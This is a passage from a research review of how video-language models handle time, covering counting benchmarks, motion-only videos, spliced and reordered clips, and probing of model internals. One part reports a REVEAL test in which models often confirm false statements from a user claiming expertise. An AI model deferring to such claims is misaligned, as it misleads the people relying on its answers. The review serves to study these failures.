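*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) tests how well automatic methods catch hallucinations. Its benchmark, VidHalLoc, has 2,000 pairs of statements about videos. One statement in each pair is correct, and the other has a single detail changed. A detector gets credit only if it accepts the correct statement and rejects the false one, so random guessing would score 25%.

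The choice of judge matters a great deal, since the best of four dedicated detectors scored 34.63%, while Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 83.63%. Five of the eight error types concern entities, such as a wrong object, number or colour, and the other three concern actions, the order of events and camera movement. A high overall score is weak evidence that a judge can recognise errors of order, because each type has 250 pairs and a detector could fail every pair about order and still score 87.5%.

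Judges may also have less information than the detectors in VidHalLoc did. The judges in *RVG-Bench* read captions of the videos, along with the correct answers and time ranges. If a caption leaves out a brief event, the judge may label a model's correct observation a hallucination, or fail to notice that the model missed the event. The two judges gave the same main label to 80% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers and 70% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, but because both read captions, their agreement doesn't rule out mistakes caused by the captions. Synthetic videos reduce this problem because researchers can check answers against an exact record of events.

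A method that separates models well on one set of videos can also fail on another. Gong and colleagues used Dr.V, a diagnostic tool that checks the claims in an answer against sampled frames. On long videos from Dr.V-Bench, it separated the three systems clearly and found that 42% to 65% of their correct answers lacked enough support from the video. In the main experiment, it reported hallucinations in almost every answer. Its results barely changed when the systems received the right part of the video, even though their accuracy rose by about 17 points. The researchers suggest that long answers contain so many claims, and the tool samples so few frames, that it almost always finds something unsupported.

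## Synthetic videos in which only timing varies

The program that draws a synthetic video can also log the time of every event, so researchers can check a model's answers without relying on captions. They can also make the picture so simple that recognising the objects is trivial. If a model miscounts how often a ball hits a wall in an otherwise empty scene, it probably missed some contacts, merged several into one, invented some or lost count, rather than mistaking the ball for something else.

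### Counting bounces, blinks and state changes

Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, generated 2,190 videos of 24 seconds each and asked models to count one of three kinds of event:

- Bounces: a ball touches a wall.
- Blinks: an object flashes briefly.
- State changes: a diagram switches from one state to another and stays there until the next change.

The videos contained 0 to 12 events, at rates from 0.5 to 4 events per second (Hz). Each combination had ten videos with different colours, shapes and starting points. The events came at regular intervals, so 12 events took 24 seconds at 0.5 Hz and three seconds at 4 Hz.

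The main model was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received about one frame per second. Its prompt was to list every event with its time and a running count, then give a total. A program matched the listed times to the log, allowing an error of up to half the interval between events.

In the table, a list counts as good if its F1 score is at least 0.80. F1 combines the share of real events that the model listed with the share of listed events that were real.

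| Events | Correct total (%) | Real events recovered (%) | Correct total, poor list (%) | Wrong total, good list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounces | 19.6 | 31.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Blinks | 6.4 | 13.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| State changes | 37.1 | 48.1 | 10.8 | 3.1 |
| Average | 21.1 | 31.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 |

On blinks, Gemini scored below the 11% it would have got by always answering with the same positive number, such as three.

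Baskar and colleagues called a count reliable at a given rate if Gemini got at least eight of ten videos right at that count and at every smaller count above zero. Gemini reliably counted up to 12 state changes at 0.5 and 1.0 Hz, but only up to two at 1.5 Hz. It reliably counted up to ten bounces at 0.5 Hz, but no number of them reliably at 1.0 Hz or above. It never counted blinks reliably, even when there was only one.

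An event counts as recovered here if the model gets its time right, even if other details are wrong. Gemini matched 3,907 events to the log, but for 1,556 of them it got another detail wrong, such as which wall the ball touched.

Gemini's counts were less accurate when videos had more events, even though it recovered about the same share of them. At rates up to 2 Hz, it recovered about 46% of events both in videos with one to three events and in videos with five or more. But its totals were correct in 47.7% of the videos with few events and 29.2% of those with many. This fits the explanation that errors compound.

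Gemini also went from listing too many events to listing too few as their number and rate increased. It listed an average of 1.19 events for every real one when there were few events at low rates, but only 0.28 when there were many at high rates, where just 0.2% of its totals were correct. By contrast, Qwen3-VL-8B, one of several open models in the study, gave 88,506 timestamps that matched no event, in videos with 12,223 real events.

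### Good lists with wrong totals

Most of Gemini's wrong totals came with lists of events that were already wrong. Only 2.3% of the videos that had events resulted in a good list with a wrong total. This combination should be common if Gemini usually detected the events and then reasoned badly about them, so its rarity counts against bad reasoning as the main explanation.

The 2.3% figure is low partly because Gemini rarely produced a good list. Its total was correct in about 21% of videos, including 5.7% where the list was poor, which leaves about 15% with both a correct total and a good list. Adding the 2.3% with a good list but a wrong total gives good lists in roughly 18% of videos. About 13% of those good lists had a wrong total, so Gemini sometimes failed at the last step even when the earlier ones had gone well.

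A good list can also be incomplete. If a model lists two of three bounces and answers "two", all its listed events are real and it has found two-thirds of the bounces, which gives an F1 score of exactly 0.80. The answer therefore counts as a good list with a wrong total, although the model counted its listed events correctly and only missed a bounce. In some clearer cases, Gemini listed all five or six events correctly and then gave a total of four or five.

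GPT-5.6 Sol had a much higher rate: at one frame per second, 29.7% of its answers combined a good list with a wrong total. Many of these lists may have been incomplete, since it recovered only 62.2% of events on average. Still, Gemini's 2.3% can't be treated as typical of video models.

Counting a finished list is also an easy form of reasoning, so a model that rarely fails at it could still be bad at comparing events or working out what happened between two frames. The list may also differ from what the model's internal features encode, and an event missing from the list may still be present in those features. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tested models on 42,000 real and synthetic clips of repeated actions and found that accuracy collapsed at high counts. Even when the answers were wrong, probes could recover substantial information about the count from the models' final layer.

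### Correct totals with poor lists

In 5.7% of videos with events, Gemini gave the correct total but a poor list of event times. These cases made up more than a quarter of its correct totals. For example, if a ball hits a wall at 2, 4 and 6 seconds and a model lists hits at 2, 9 and 15 seconds, it has missed two events and invented two, but its total of three is correct. A benchmark that scored only the total would mark this answer as correct.

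Some of the listed events that didn't match may be real events with slightly wrong times. At 4 Hz, a listed time had to be within 0.125 seconds of the event to match, although the frames were a second apart. When Baskar and colleagues allowed an error of one second at every rate, the share of correct totals with poor lists fell from 5.7% to 1.9%, and the average share of events Gemini recovered rose from 31.2% to 41.2%.

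### Events between frames

One objection is that Gemini never received many of the events. To tell one blink from the next, a model needs at least one frame with the flash and one without it, which at one frame per second is possible only up to about 0.5 Hz. Even then, a short flash can fall between frames. Because the blinks are regular, frames exactly one second apart would catch either every flash in a 0.5 Hz video or none of them. If each flash lasted 0.2 seconds, the frames would miss every flash in 80% of videos.

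State changes are easier to sample because each state lasts until the next change. At 1.0 Hz, each state lasts a second and should appear in about one frame. At 1.5 Hz, there are three states for every two frames, so a third of the states never appear. Gemini's reliable range also fell from 12 changes to two at this rate. Frame sampling alone could therefore explain much of the pattern in the main results, including the failure on blinks.

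To test this, Baskar and colleagues supplied more frames. At four frames per second, accuracy on bounces rose only from 19.6% to 29.3%. This small gain is weak evidence against the sampling explanation, because four frames per second can separate such events only up to about 2 Hz, and half of the tested rates were higher. The result at ten frames per second is more convincing because that rate is high enough for every event rate in the study. Gemini then counted single bounces reliably at all rates, but there was still no range of high counts over which its performance was stable. Sparse sampling therefore explains why it missed isolated fast events, but not why it failed on long sequences.

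The researchers also gave Gemini three keyframes for each bounce, one at the moment of contact and the others 0.1 seconds before and after. Gemini no longer had to search the video, and its accuracy rose to 68.6%. Accuracy was almost perfect up to five bounces, but fell to 66% at six, 57% at eight and nearly zero at ten or more.

Keyframes may reveal the answer, because a model could count the images and divide by three. The 68.6% is therefore an upper estimate of the benefit of better access to the events. The collapse at ten bounces is harder to dismiss, since it happened despite this hint. Baskar and colleagues attribute it to trouble retaining or adding up events, but trouble handling 30 or more separate images could produce the same result.

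Keyframes did not help with every kind of event:

- On blinks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.1% at one frame per second, 14.4% at two and 76.4% with keyframes. This fits the explanation that it had mostly missed the flashes.
- On state changes, Gemini's accuracy fell from about 37% to 6.3% with keyframes, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 8.5%.
- Qwen3-VL-8B improved on state changes, from 26.6% to 69.4%.

Baskar and colleagues suggest that keyframes remove the context needed to follow the state. But the state does not change between events, so the frames before and after each change should still show every state in order. Qwen's gain also suggests that the frames contained enough information. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol may have had trouble with the unusual format.

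Format may also have affected the lists. With four frames per second, Gemini's average F1 score fell from 36.6% to 3.7%, although its totals improved. Baskar and colleagues take this as evidence that extra frames can raise accuracy without helping a model recover events better. Alternatively, Gemini may have misjudged the time between frames. If it treated frames 0.25 seconds apart as one second apart, for example, it could see a bounce correctly and still list the wrong time.

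Changing the prompt barely affected the totals. Telling Gemini to think step by step left accuracy on bounces at 19.5%. With that prompt, Gemini found 48.5% of the real events instead of 31.5%, but it listed more than twice as many events as occurred.

Baskar and colleagues report no human scores. People would probably have little trouble counting 12 state changes over 24 seconds, but they, too, might miscount 12 blinks in three seconds. Failures at low rates are therefore better evidence of a gap between models and people than failures at high rates.

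### Shapes that appear only in motion

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) removed all the information from single frames in *Time Blindness*. Their benchmark, SpookyBench, has 451 videos in which every frame looks like random black-and-white speckle. In the videos of words and objects, the speckle inside the shape moves one way and the speckle outside it the other way. People group the dots that move together and see the shape, which disappears when the video pauses. A smaller set of videos shows moving scenes in a similar way.

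Six people identified 98% of the words, objects and scenes on average. All 29 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0%. Most of the questions are about which word or object the video shows, so they would normally count as object identification. The models failed because recognising the object required combining frames over time. Perception can depend on time even when a question doesn't mention the order of events.

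Frame sampling is again a possible explanation. When Upadhyay and colleagues lowered the frame rate for three people, accuracy fell from 95.0% at 20 frames per second to 59.4% at ten, 12.8% at five and zero at one. A model that receives one frame per second therefore can't be expected to succeed. The researchers also tested GPT-4o and three small Qwen models at rates up to 30 frames per second, and all four still scored 0%. Higher frame rates might still help Gemini, which was not part of this test.

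Shrinking or compressing the frames could also destroy the signal. The speckles are one to three pixels wide in a 960 by 540 frame, so averaging neighbouring pixels to shrink the frame can blur them together, and video compression can discard fine noise. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test whether the pattern survives these steps. They trained two vision encoders to detect whether a video contained a hidden shape, and both stayed close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. But the encoders received frames of only 256 by 256 pixels, which may have been too small to preserve the pattern.

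The models could recognise many of the shapes once they were visible in single frames. Upadhyay and colleagues used a standard motion-detection program to find the edges between areas moving in different directions, and drew those edges on the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose to 51.5%. The videos therefore contained usable information that the models did not extract on their own. The researchers would need to run the same program on the smaller frames that reach the vision encoder to rule out the possibility that shrinking the frames removed this information.

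They also trained two models on up to 1,100 similar videos, but neither improved on new ones. They conclude that the models' architecture prevents them from perceiving such patterns. The evidence for this is limited, because 1,100 videos may be too few to teach a new kind of perception. Also, no amount of training would help if shrinking had already removed the pattern.

Newer models have done little better on similar videos. For *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 600 three-second videos in which moving dots form text, a rotating object or a person performing an action. Each question had six options, so guessing would score 16.7%. The table shows the range of scores for ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, at ten frames per second.

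| What the dots show | With moving background dots (%) | Without background dots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.0–21.5 | 94.5–100 |
| Objects | 13.0–24.5 | 59.6–78.5 |
| Human actions | 16.7–23.0 | 21.5–33.2 |

People scored at least 98.8% in every category. Sampling could still explain some of the models' failure with background dots, since even people needed more than ten frames per second for many of SpookyBench's videos.

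The results on human actions are the most relevant to recognising events. Each action is shown as a few dots that move like parts of a body. Even without background dots to hide them, the best model scored only 33.2%, while people scored 100%. Text without background dots is visible in a single frame, so a model can score highly on it without perceiving motion.

Models also do badly on motion without dots. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could identify how a camera was moving. People scored 98%, eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, and guessing would score 16.7%. In a separate test, models often answered that a car had stayed in its lane when it had changed lanes. They may be relying on a prior, since cars usually stay in their lanes.

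### From toy videos to natural ones

Baskar and colleagues also tested Gemini on about 150 natural clips of repeated exercises. Most of its correct answers were for clips with fewer than four repetitions, and its accuracy was often zero for those with more than six. The pattern resembles the one in synthetic videos, but the researchers could not control the rate or compare Gemini's list with an exact log. The clips also had moving cameras and partly hidden people, which could make repetitions harder to see.

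Liu and colleagues found that counting was also the hardest of the four tasks in *Moment-Video*, which uses brief events from natural footage, games and screen recordings. The best of 34 models scored 39.6% overall. These results suggest that models also struggle with brief or repeated events outside toy videos, though the cause may differ.

Natural videos can be easier in some ways, because actions often leave traces in later frames and priors can help a model fill in events it missed. A model that misses a blink in a synthetic video cannot recover it from later frames or use priors to guess how many times the shape blinked. Synthetic videos therefore show little about how often priors help or mislead a model.

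These synthetic videos also omit some sources of error. The events in *The Low-Frequency Trap* are regular and nearly identical, and each clip lasts only 24 seconds. A model doesn't have to tell similar people apart, connect an action with the person who performed it, or find one moment in an hour of footage.

The largest gap is between counting events and ordering them. A model could lose count of 12 blinks and still know that the cook salted the water before putting on the lid, or count both actions correctly and get their order wrong. Most questions about order involve only two events, so Gemini's failures at high counts are weak evidence of how well it answers them.

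## Spliced, reordered and reversed videos

Researchers can also edit real footage to change how events connect in time while keeping the same people and objects. A splice puts unrelated events in one video, reordering puts familiar steps in an unusual sequence, and reversal makes an action run backwards. These edits test two explanations for errors about order and past episodes. If models attach real events to the wrong people or moments, a false detail should mislead them most when it comes from elsewhere in the same video. If models rely on priors over the evidence, they should describe what usually happens instead of what the edited video shows.

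### Advertisements spliced into other videos

Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026), in *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models*, inserted short advertisements into longer videos. In one illustration, a McDonald's advertisement interrupts a documentary about the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Their benchmark, DistractionBench, has three kinds of yes/no question:

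- Whether the main subject did something that involves an object only the advertisement shows, such as Tyson eating McDonald's. The correct answer is no.
- Whether the subject did something that involves an object absent from the whole video, such as Tyson eating ramen. The correct answer is again no.
- Whether the subject did something that the video really shows, such as Tyson explaining black holes. The correct answer is yes.

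The ramen question controls for yes-bias. Tyson eats neither ramen nor McDonald's, so yes-bias should cause as many errors about ramen as about McDonald's. A higher error rate for McDonald's suggests that its appearance elsewhere in the video affects the answer.

Chew and colleagues also joined short clips of unrelated actions and collected YouTube videos with real sponsored segments. The table gives the mean error rates of 11 open models, and the error rates of people and a GPT-5.5 agent on details from another segment.

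| Videos | Detail from another segment (%) | Detail absent from the video (%) | True fact denied (%) | GPT-5.5 agent, other segment (%) | People, other segment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spliced advertisements | 26.5 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Two joined clips | 23.9 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Five joined clips | 27.1 | 11.6 | 16.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Real sponsored segments | 30.2 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

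People answered only 270 questions in total, but they made no errors of any kind on the spliced advertisements.

Chew and colleagues attribute the models' errors primarily to mixing events from different segments. With spliced advertisements, the models' error rate was 26.5% for details from the advertisement, 14.3 percentage points higher than for absent details. That difference is 54% of the error rate for advertisement details, so a bias toward answering yes and other general causes could account for almost half of these errors.

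Qwen3-VL-8B is an exception with spliced advertisements, where it was wrong about 3.5% of details from the advertisement and 3.6% of absent details. However, it denied 19.6% of true facts, so a tendency to say no may have hidden some misbinding. The difference did appear with two joined clips, where its error rates were 6.8% and 0.7%. The GPT-5.5 agent made far fewer errors than most of the open models, but it too was wrong more often about details from the advertisement (5.1%) than about absent ones (2.4%). It also denied 15.7% of true facts.

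Chew and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B between 8 and 256 frames. Extra frames helped it recognise true facts but did not reduce its errors about details from another segment. In some other models those errors increased, perhaps because the models received more frames of the distracting segment. For models limited to 32 frames or fewer, the researchers took at least a quarter of the frames from the advertisement. Ordinary sampling might miss a short advertisement, so these models might mix up events less often in normal use.

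In videos made of five clips, models made more of these errors when the two relevant segments were closer together, which suggests that they partly confuse when things happened. A model could also make these errors without representing Tyson as eating anything, by detecting Tyson and McDonald's separately and saying yes because both are in the video. If that were the only cause, however, the distance between the segments should not matter.

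Misbinding could also cause models to score differently on object and order questions in EgoIllusion. The false object questions name things that are absent from the video, while the false order questions reverse two events that did occur. A model that checks only whether the objects and events in a question appear in the video could reject the absent object and still accept the wrong order.

### Details borrowed from the same video

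McDonald's is unrelated to Tyson's documentary, but in *ELV-Halluc*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case, in which the false detail comes from a similar event. Their 200 videos average 11 minutes, and each shows a series of distinct events on one topic, such as the items in a news broadcast or the goals in a football match.

For each event, people corrected a caption written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o then made two false versions, one with a detail from another event in the video and one with a detail that appears nowhere in it. In one true caption, for example, LeBron James dribbled past Marreese Speights. The first false version replaces Speights with Shaun Livingston, who appears in an earlier event, and the second replaces him with Kevin Durant, who is not in the video.

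The model must say whether each caption is entirely correct. As in VideoHallucer, it must answer both questions in a pair correctly, here one about the true caption and one about a false version. Lu and colleagues calculate what they call the semantic aggregation hallucination ratio:

(out-of-video accuracy − in-video accuracy) / (1 − in-video accuracy)

"Out-of-video" refers to invented details and "in-video" to borrowed ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22.0% on pairs with invented details and 14.4% on pairs with borrowed ones, which gives:

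(0.220 − 0.144) / (1 − 0.144) = 0.076 / 0.856 = 8.9%

Lu and colleagues report this as 8.8%, meaning that about 9% of the model's failures on borrowed details did not occur with invented ones. Fifteen of the 16 models did worse on borrowed details, but the average gap was only 3.0 points.

The ratio probably understates misbinding, because a model that rejects the true caption fails both pairs. Suppose a model accepts 40 of 100 true captions, and in those 40 cases it rejects 22 invented versions and 14 borrowed ones. It fails 86 pairs with borrowed versions and 78 with invented ones, a difference of eight, so the ratio is 8/86, or 9%. But 60 of the 86 failures come from rejecting the true caption. The eight extra failures make up 31% of the remaining 26.

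A model can also have a low ratio and still perform poorly. GPT-4o's ratio was 1.0%, but it scored below 10% on both kinds of pair, under the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always answered yes would score zero on both and have a ratio of zero. Gong and colleagues found a ratio of −0.5% and an accuracy of 0.6% for the video agent EVA. *EVA* (2026), the paper that introduced the agent, reports a ratio of 5%.

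Averages over different kinds of detail can also mislead. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's ratio was only 0.2%, but it did 8.0 points worse with borrowed than with invented visual details, such as colours and on-screen text, and 8.0 points better with borrowed than with invented statements about the overall situation, such as who was winning. Among the 14 open models, the average gap was 6.1 points for visual details, 4.1 for objects and 2.8 for actions. Misbinding therefore affects objects as well as events, although asking whether an object appears anywhere would not detect it.

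In the four models that Lu and colleagues examined, the ratio tended to rise with the number of events in a video but not consistently with its length. This fits misbinding, because more events give a model more details to confuse. For most models, extra frames raised both accuracy and the ratio. Some of the rise in the ratio may come from the scoring, since a model that fails almost every pair has little room for a gap between them.

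The supplement to *ELV-Halluc* (CVPR 2026) reports how Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention was distributed across video frames. Attention weights determine how much each frame contributes to a step of the model's computation. The researchers calculated the average position of the attended frames and compared it with the segment that the caption described. In the last third of the model's layers, a borrowed detail shifted attention away from the right segment about twice as far as an invented one did (0.115 against 0.058 on their scale). In earlier layers, attention hardly shifted at all.

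This is consistent with a model mixing up segments, but it does not show that the drift caused the errors. The drift was largest for statements about the overall situation. If it caused the errors, the same model should have done worse on those statements with borrowed details than with invented ones, but it did 6.3 points better.

A model's ratio also correlated more strongly with how well it located events in time (rank correlation 0.74) than with its general video ability (0.10). Both correlations use the ratio with its sign reversed, so that higher values mean better performance.

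### Pictures divided between frames

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* introduces a benchmark, REVEAL, that includes a test of whether models can combine frames that each show only part of a scene. The researchers replaced each frame of a video with four copies, each black except for narrow strips that showed about 19% of the picture. The strips differed between copies, so the whole scene became visible over a short run of frames.

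On questions about time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% on the original videos to 8% on the divided ones, and GPT-5-nano's fell from 57% to 19%. People correctly answered 97% of the questions they had got right on the originals, though they saw only 25 videos. The models' new errors were not necessarily all hallucinations, because the models could also answer that the video did not contain enough information.

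Dividing the picture also multiplies the number of frames, so models with a fixed frame limit received less of it. In a simpler test, the researchers cut a still image into quarters and showed them either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% on the sequence and 76% on the grid, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4% and 48%, and people scored 84% and 96%. The sequence had only four frames, so sparse sampling is unlikely to explain why the models made less use of the same evidence when it was spread over time.

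### Cooking steps in an unusual order

REVEAL rearranges segments of cooking videos so that the order of events differs from the usual one. For example, someone might serve the food before cooking it. Models must identify the first action, the last action or the whole sequence. REVEAL also includes such questions about blank and unrelated videos, where the correct answer is that the video is blank or the action is absent.

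| | Reordered steps (%) | Blank video (%) | Errors that match the usual order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9 | 100.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 9.3 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0 | 14.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.4 | 15.6 | 64.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 17.2 | 18.1 | 62.9 |

The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on what usually happens. The clearest evidence comes from the blank videos, where the models had only the question and their priors to work from. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded correctly to only 9.3% of these questions, and to 1.0% when the blank video lasted 45 seconds instead of 10.

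The last column is weaker evidence that priors override what models perceive, because it pools errors from all three kinds of video. If each kind had the same number of questions, about 61% of Gemini's errors would come from blank videos, which contain no evidence to override, and only 21% from reordered ones. Gemini also answered most questions about reordered steps correctly, so its priors usually did not override what the video showed.

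The smaller models may have failed on reordered steps because they detected the new order but didn't use it, or because they never detected it and answered with the usual order. Either failure would produce the same answers. Probes of one Qwen model, discussed in the next section, suggest that some information about the direction of time is available early in processing and lost later.

### Changes in space and changes in time

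Another test in REVEAL comes closer to comparing objects and time directly. It adds anomalies to videos of everyday activities. The spatial anomalies include inserted objects, colour shifts and visual noise. The temporal ones include shuffled frames, mixed scenes and cuts of several seconds. Models describe the video and answer questions about anomalies, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether they found the anomaly.

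A separate test removes a segment that shows an action. The model has to choose the sequence of actions that remains, from four options.

| | Spatial anomalies found (%) | Temporal anomalies found (%) | Correct sequence after a removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 97.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 30.6 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 15.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8 | 9.3 | 64.0 |
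| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.4 | 3.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2 | 2.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3 | 2.9 | 32.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost matched people on spatial anomalies but scored 66.4 points below them on temporal ones. People did slightly better on the temporal anomalies than on the spatial ones, so harder questions cannot explain this gap. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model found almost three times as many spatial anomalies as the smallest, but no more temporal ones.

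This gap is much larger than the one most benchmarks show between objects and event order, but the test measures something different. A model can detect a colour shift or visual noise from a single frame, but it must compare frames to detect a shuffle or cut. Ordinary edited videos also contain many cuts, so a model may have learned to treat them as normal.

The models often described shuffled and reversed videos as if events happened in their normal order. In a reversed clip of a burning candle, the candle grows back, but a model described it as melting. The model may have relied on a prior expectation that burning candles melt, but a model that cannot perceive the direction of motion would probably produce the same description.

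When a segment was removed from the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score depended heavily on the response format. It scored 38% when it had to summarise the video in its own words without adding the missing action, compared with 70% on multiple choice. People scored 78% and 82% respectively. Gemini may have recognised that a step was missing when the options mentioned that possibility, but supplied the step when it wrote freely.

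Another REVEAL test uses the same format for false statements about event order and object attributes. A user who claims to be a video expert makes a false statement and asks the model to confirm it. Some statements swap the order of two events, and others change an object's attribute, such as glass to wood. The 11 models were about equally easy to mislead on both, rejecting an average of 38.5% of the statements about order and 37.9% of those about attributes. People rejected 96.2% and 85.0%, so the gap between models and people was larger on order. All the statements were false, so the models' low scores could come from yes-bias as well as from deference to the user.

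### A missing moment of contact

People sometimes fill in missing events too. In a 2011 experiment by Brent Strickland and Frank Keil, people watched videos edited to remove a moment of contact, such as a foot striking a ball. They often reported seeing the contact if the next shot implied it.

Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, adapted this experiment for video models, using 20 videos. They showed each model an edited video and then a single frame of the contact, and asked whether that frame had appeared in the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for 83% of the frames that had appeared and 67% of those that had not. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered yes for 57% and 37%.

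Gemini and Qwen both scored 0.51 on a standard measure of how well a model tells two cases apart, regardless of any preference for one answer. Gemini was therefore no worse than Qwen at telling whether a frame had appeared, but it was more inclined to say yes. If the models had filled in the contact from priors, they should have said yes more often when the next shot implied contact. Chakraborty and colleagues found only a partial effect of this kind in Gemini and none in Qwen, with too few videos to settle the question. A bias toward yes is the simpler explanation for most of these errors.

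### Whether the answer changes when the order does

A model that uses event order should change its answer when the order changes. Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *INFACT* by shuffling or reversing the frames of videos whose questions depend on time. Their temporal sensitivity score measures how often a model's answer changed on the questions it had answered correctly with the original video.

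Gemini 3 Flash changed 53.7% of its answers to questions about what the video showed, and GPT-5.1 changed 31.8%. The other 12 models changed between 1.2% and 26.9%. Not every change reflects sensitivity to order, because unfamiliar footage can change an answer for other reasons. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, changed 28.0% of its answers to questions that depend on order, but also 9.0% of its answers to questions that do not.

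Even a perfect model might not score 100%, because reversing a video doesn't move an event that happens in the middle or change how many times a hammer hits the floor. Without human scores, it is hard to know how far the models fall short.

Eight models scored zero on a second set of questions, which ask whether the steps of a procedure, such as replacing a laptop screen, are in a logical order. Yang and colleagues describe this as temporal inertia, but a likely cause is extreme bias toward answering yes or no, because a model that always gives the same answer to these yes/no questions would also score zero.

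The scoring has another problem if the set includes procedures that were already out of order. A model that correctly answers no for such a video should answer no again after another shuffle, but the score would count this as insensitivity to order. Gemini 3 Flash changed 71.9% of its answers on this set and GPT-5.1 changed 40.2%, so some models do respond to order.

In *No Place to Hide*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of videos with similar backgrounds but different actions or reversed order. To avoid rewarding models for always giving the same answer, part of the score requires a model to answer the same question correctly for both videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.2% on the combined measure for yes/no questions, the best of 15 models, while people scored 74.3%. Two-thirds of the benchmark concerns spatial details, so this overall score does not isolate errors about order.

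Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite requirement, that a correct answer should not change when a video is only degraded or overlaid with misleading text. They added captions to the videos. About a fifth were false statements written to contradict the right answer, and the rest were irrelevant. On questions about what the video showed, Gemini 3 Flash kept 91.4% of its correct answers and GPT-5.1 kept 82.3%, but VideoLLaMA2-7B kept only 56.4%. Blur, noise and compression affected most models less than the captions did. Text can therefore override visual evidence in weaker models even when the picture is clear.

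Increasing the number of frames from 8 to 32 did not consistently make models more sensitive to order. Extra frames also did not reduce misbinding in spliced videos.

### Choosing frames instead of words

Written options can help a model by naming the possible events. Chakraborty and colleagues removed this help by asking models to choose the frames that came before or after a given action. The four options were the correct frames, the same frames in reverse, scrambled frames from across the video, and frames from the opposite side of the action. If the question asked what happened after someone stood up, the last option would show what happened before.

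The ten models scored between 17.7% and 33.5%, and six scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30.0%, compared with 73.9% when the options were written. It still scored 71.5% when the researchers made the wrong descriptions harder to reject. Rewording the prompt did not close the gap.

Both the written and visual formats require a model to know which action came next, but the visual options also require it to tell whether that action is running forwards. A model that always knew which action came next but could not perceive its direction would guess between the correct and reversed frames and score 50%. Scores near 30% therefore suggest a further difficulty, such as matching events in the video to the pictures in the options.

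Gemini's written reasoning gives some support for this. It often described the events correctly but connected them to the wrong option, and in one case it identified option B as correct and then answered C. Its wrong choices were spread fairly evenly, though it most often chose frames from the wrong side of the action (37.5%). It also did worse on questions about what came before an action (27.0%) than on questions about what came after (34.6%).

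The task is also hard for people, ten of whom scored 44% on a subset of the questions. Gemini therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between guessing and human performance, and Kimi-K2.6, the best model, closed 44% of it. Much of the models' difficulty on this test may come from how similar the options look.

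## Where temporal information is lost inside the model

If a model gives the same answer after someone reorders the events in a video, the order was lost somewhere between the video and the answer. Researchers can look for the loss in open models by reading the features at each stage. Three studies that did this place the loss at different stages, and two of them report conflicting findings about the Qwen2.5-VL encoder.

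### How probing works

All three studies use probes. To test whether an encoder's features show which way a video is playing, researchers would:

1. Collect short videos and make a reversed copy of each.
2. Run all of them through the encoder, without changing it, and save the features.
3. Train a small classifier to predict "forwards" or "backwards" from the saved features.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new videos, where guessing would score 50%.

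High accuracy shows that the features contain information about direction in a form this classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and learn only that the features correlate with the property. In one experiment Belinkov describes, probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the model had learned. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the features and see whether the model's answers change.

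A high score can also reflect what the probe learned rather than what the encoder learned, since a large probe may learn the task itself (*On the data requirements of probing*, 2022). One check is to retrain the probe on random labels, which it can fit only by memorising them. Another is to probe a randomised version of the model, since a probe can decode a good deal even from its features.

Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the information may be absent or the probe may be unable to read it. A linear probe, for example, only adds up the features with fixed weights, so it can miss a property that depends on how several features interact. Some probes also ignore the order of the frames' features.

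### The case against the language model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Reasoning Transfer from Text to Video*, tested the stages of two models, LongVA-7B and VILA-8B. They made simple videos by joining clips of a person, a cat and a flower in different orders, reversing clips of flowers opening, and gradually brightening or darkening still images. They then ran three tests:

- The full models answered multiple-choice questions about eight frames from each video. They struggled to reach 70%.
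- A probe read the visual features after the projector. It scored above 90% in most cases.
- The language models answered the same questions from written captions of the frames. They got many questions about order wrong and did no better than guessing on changes in shape and brightness.

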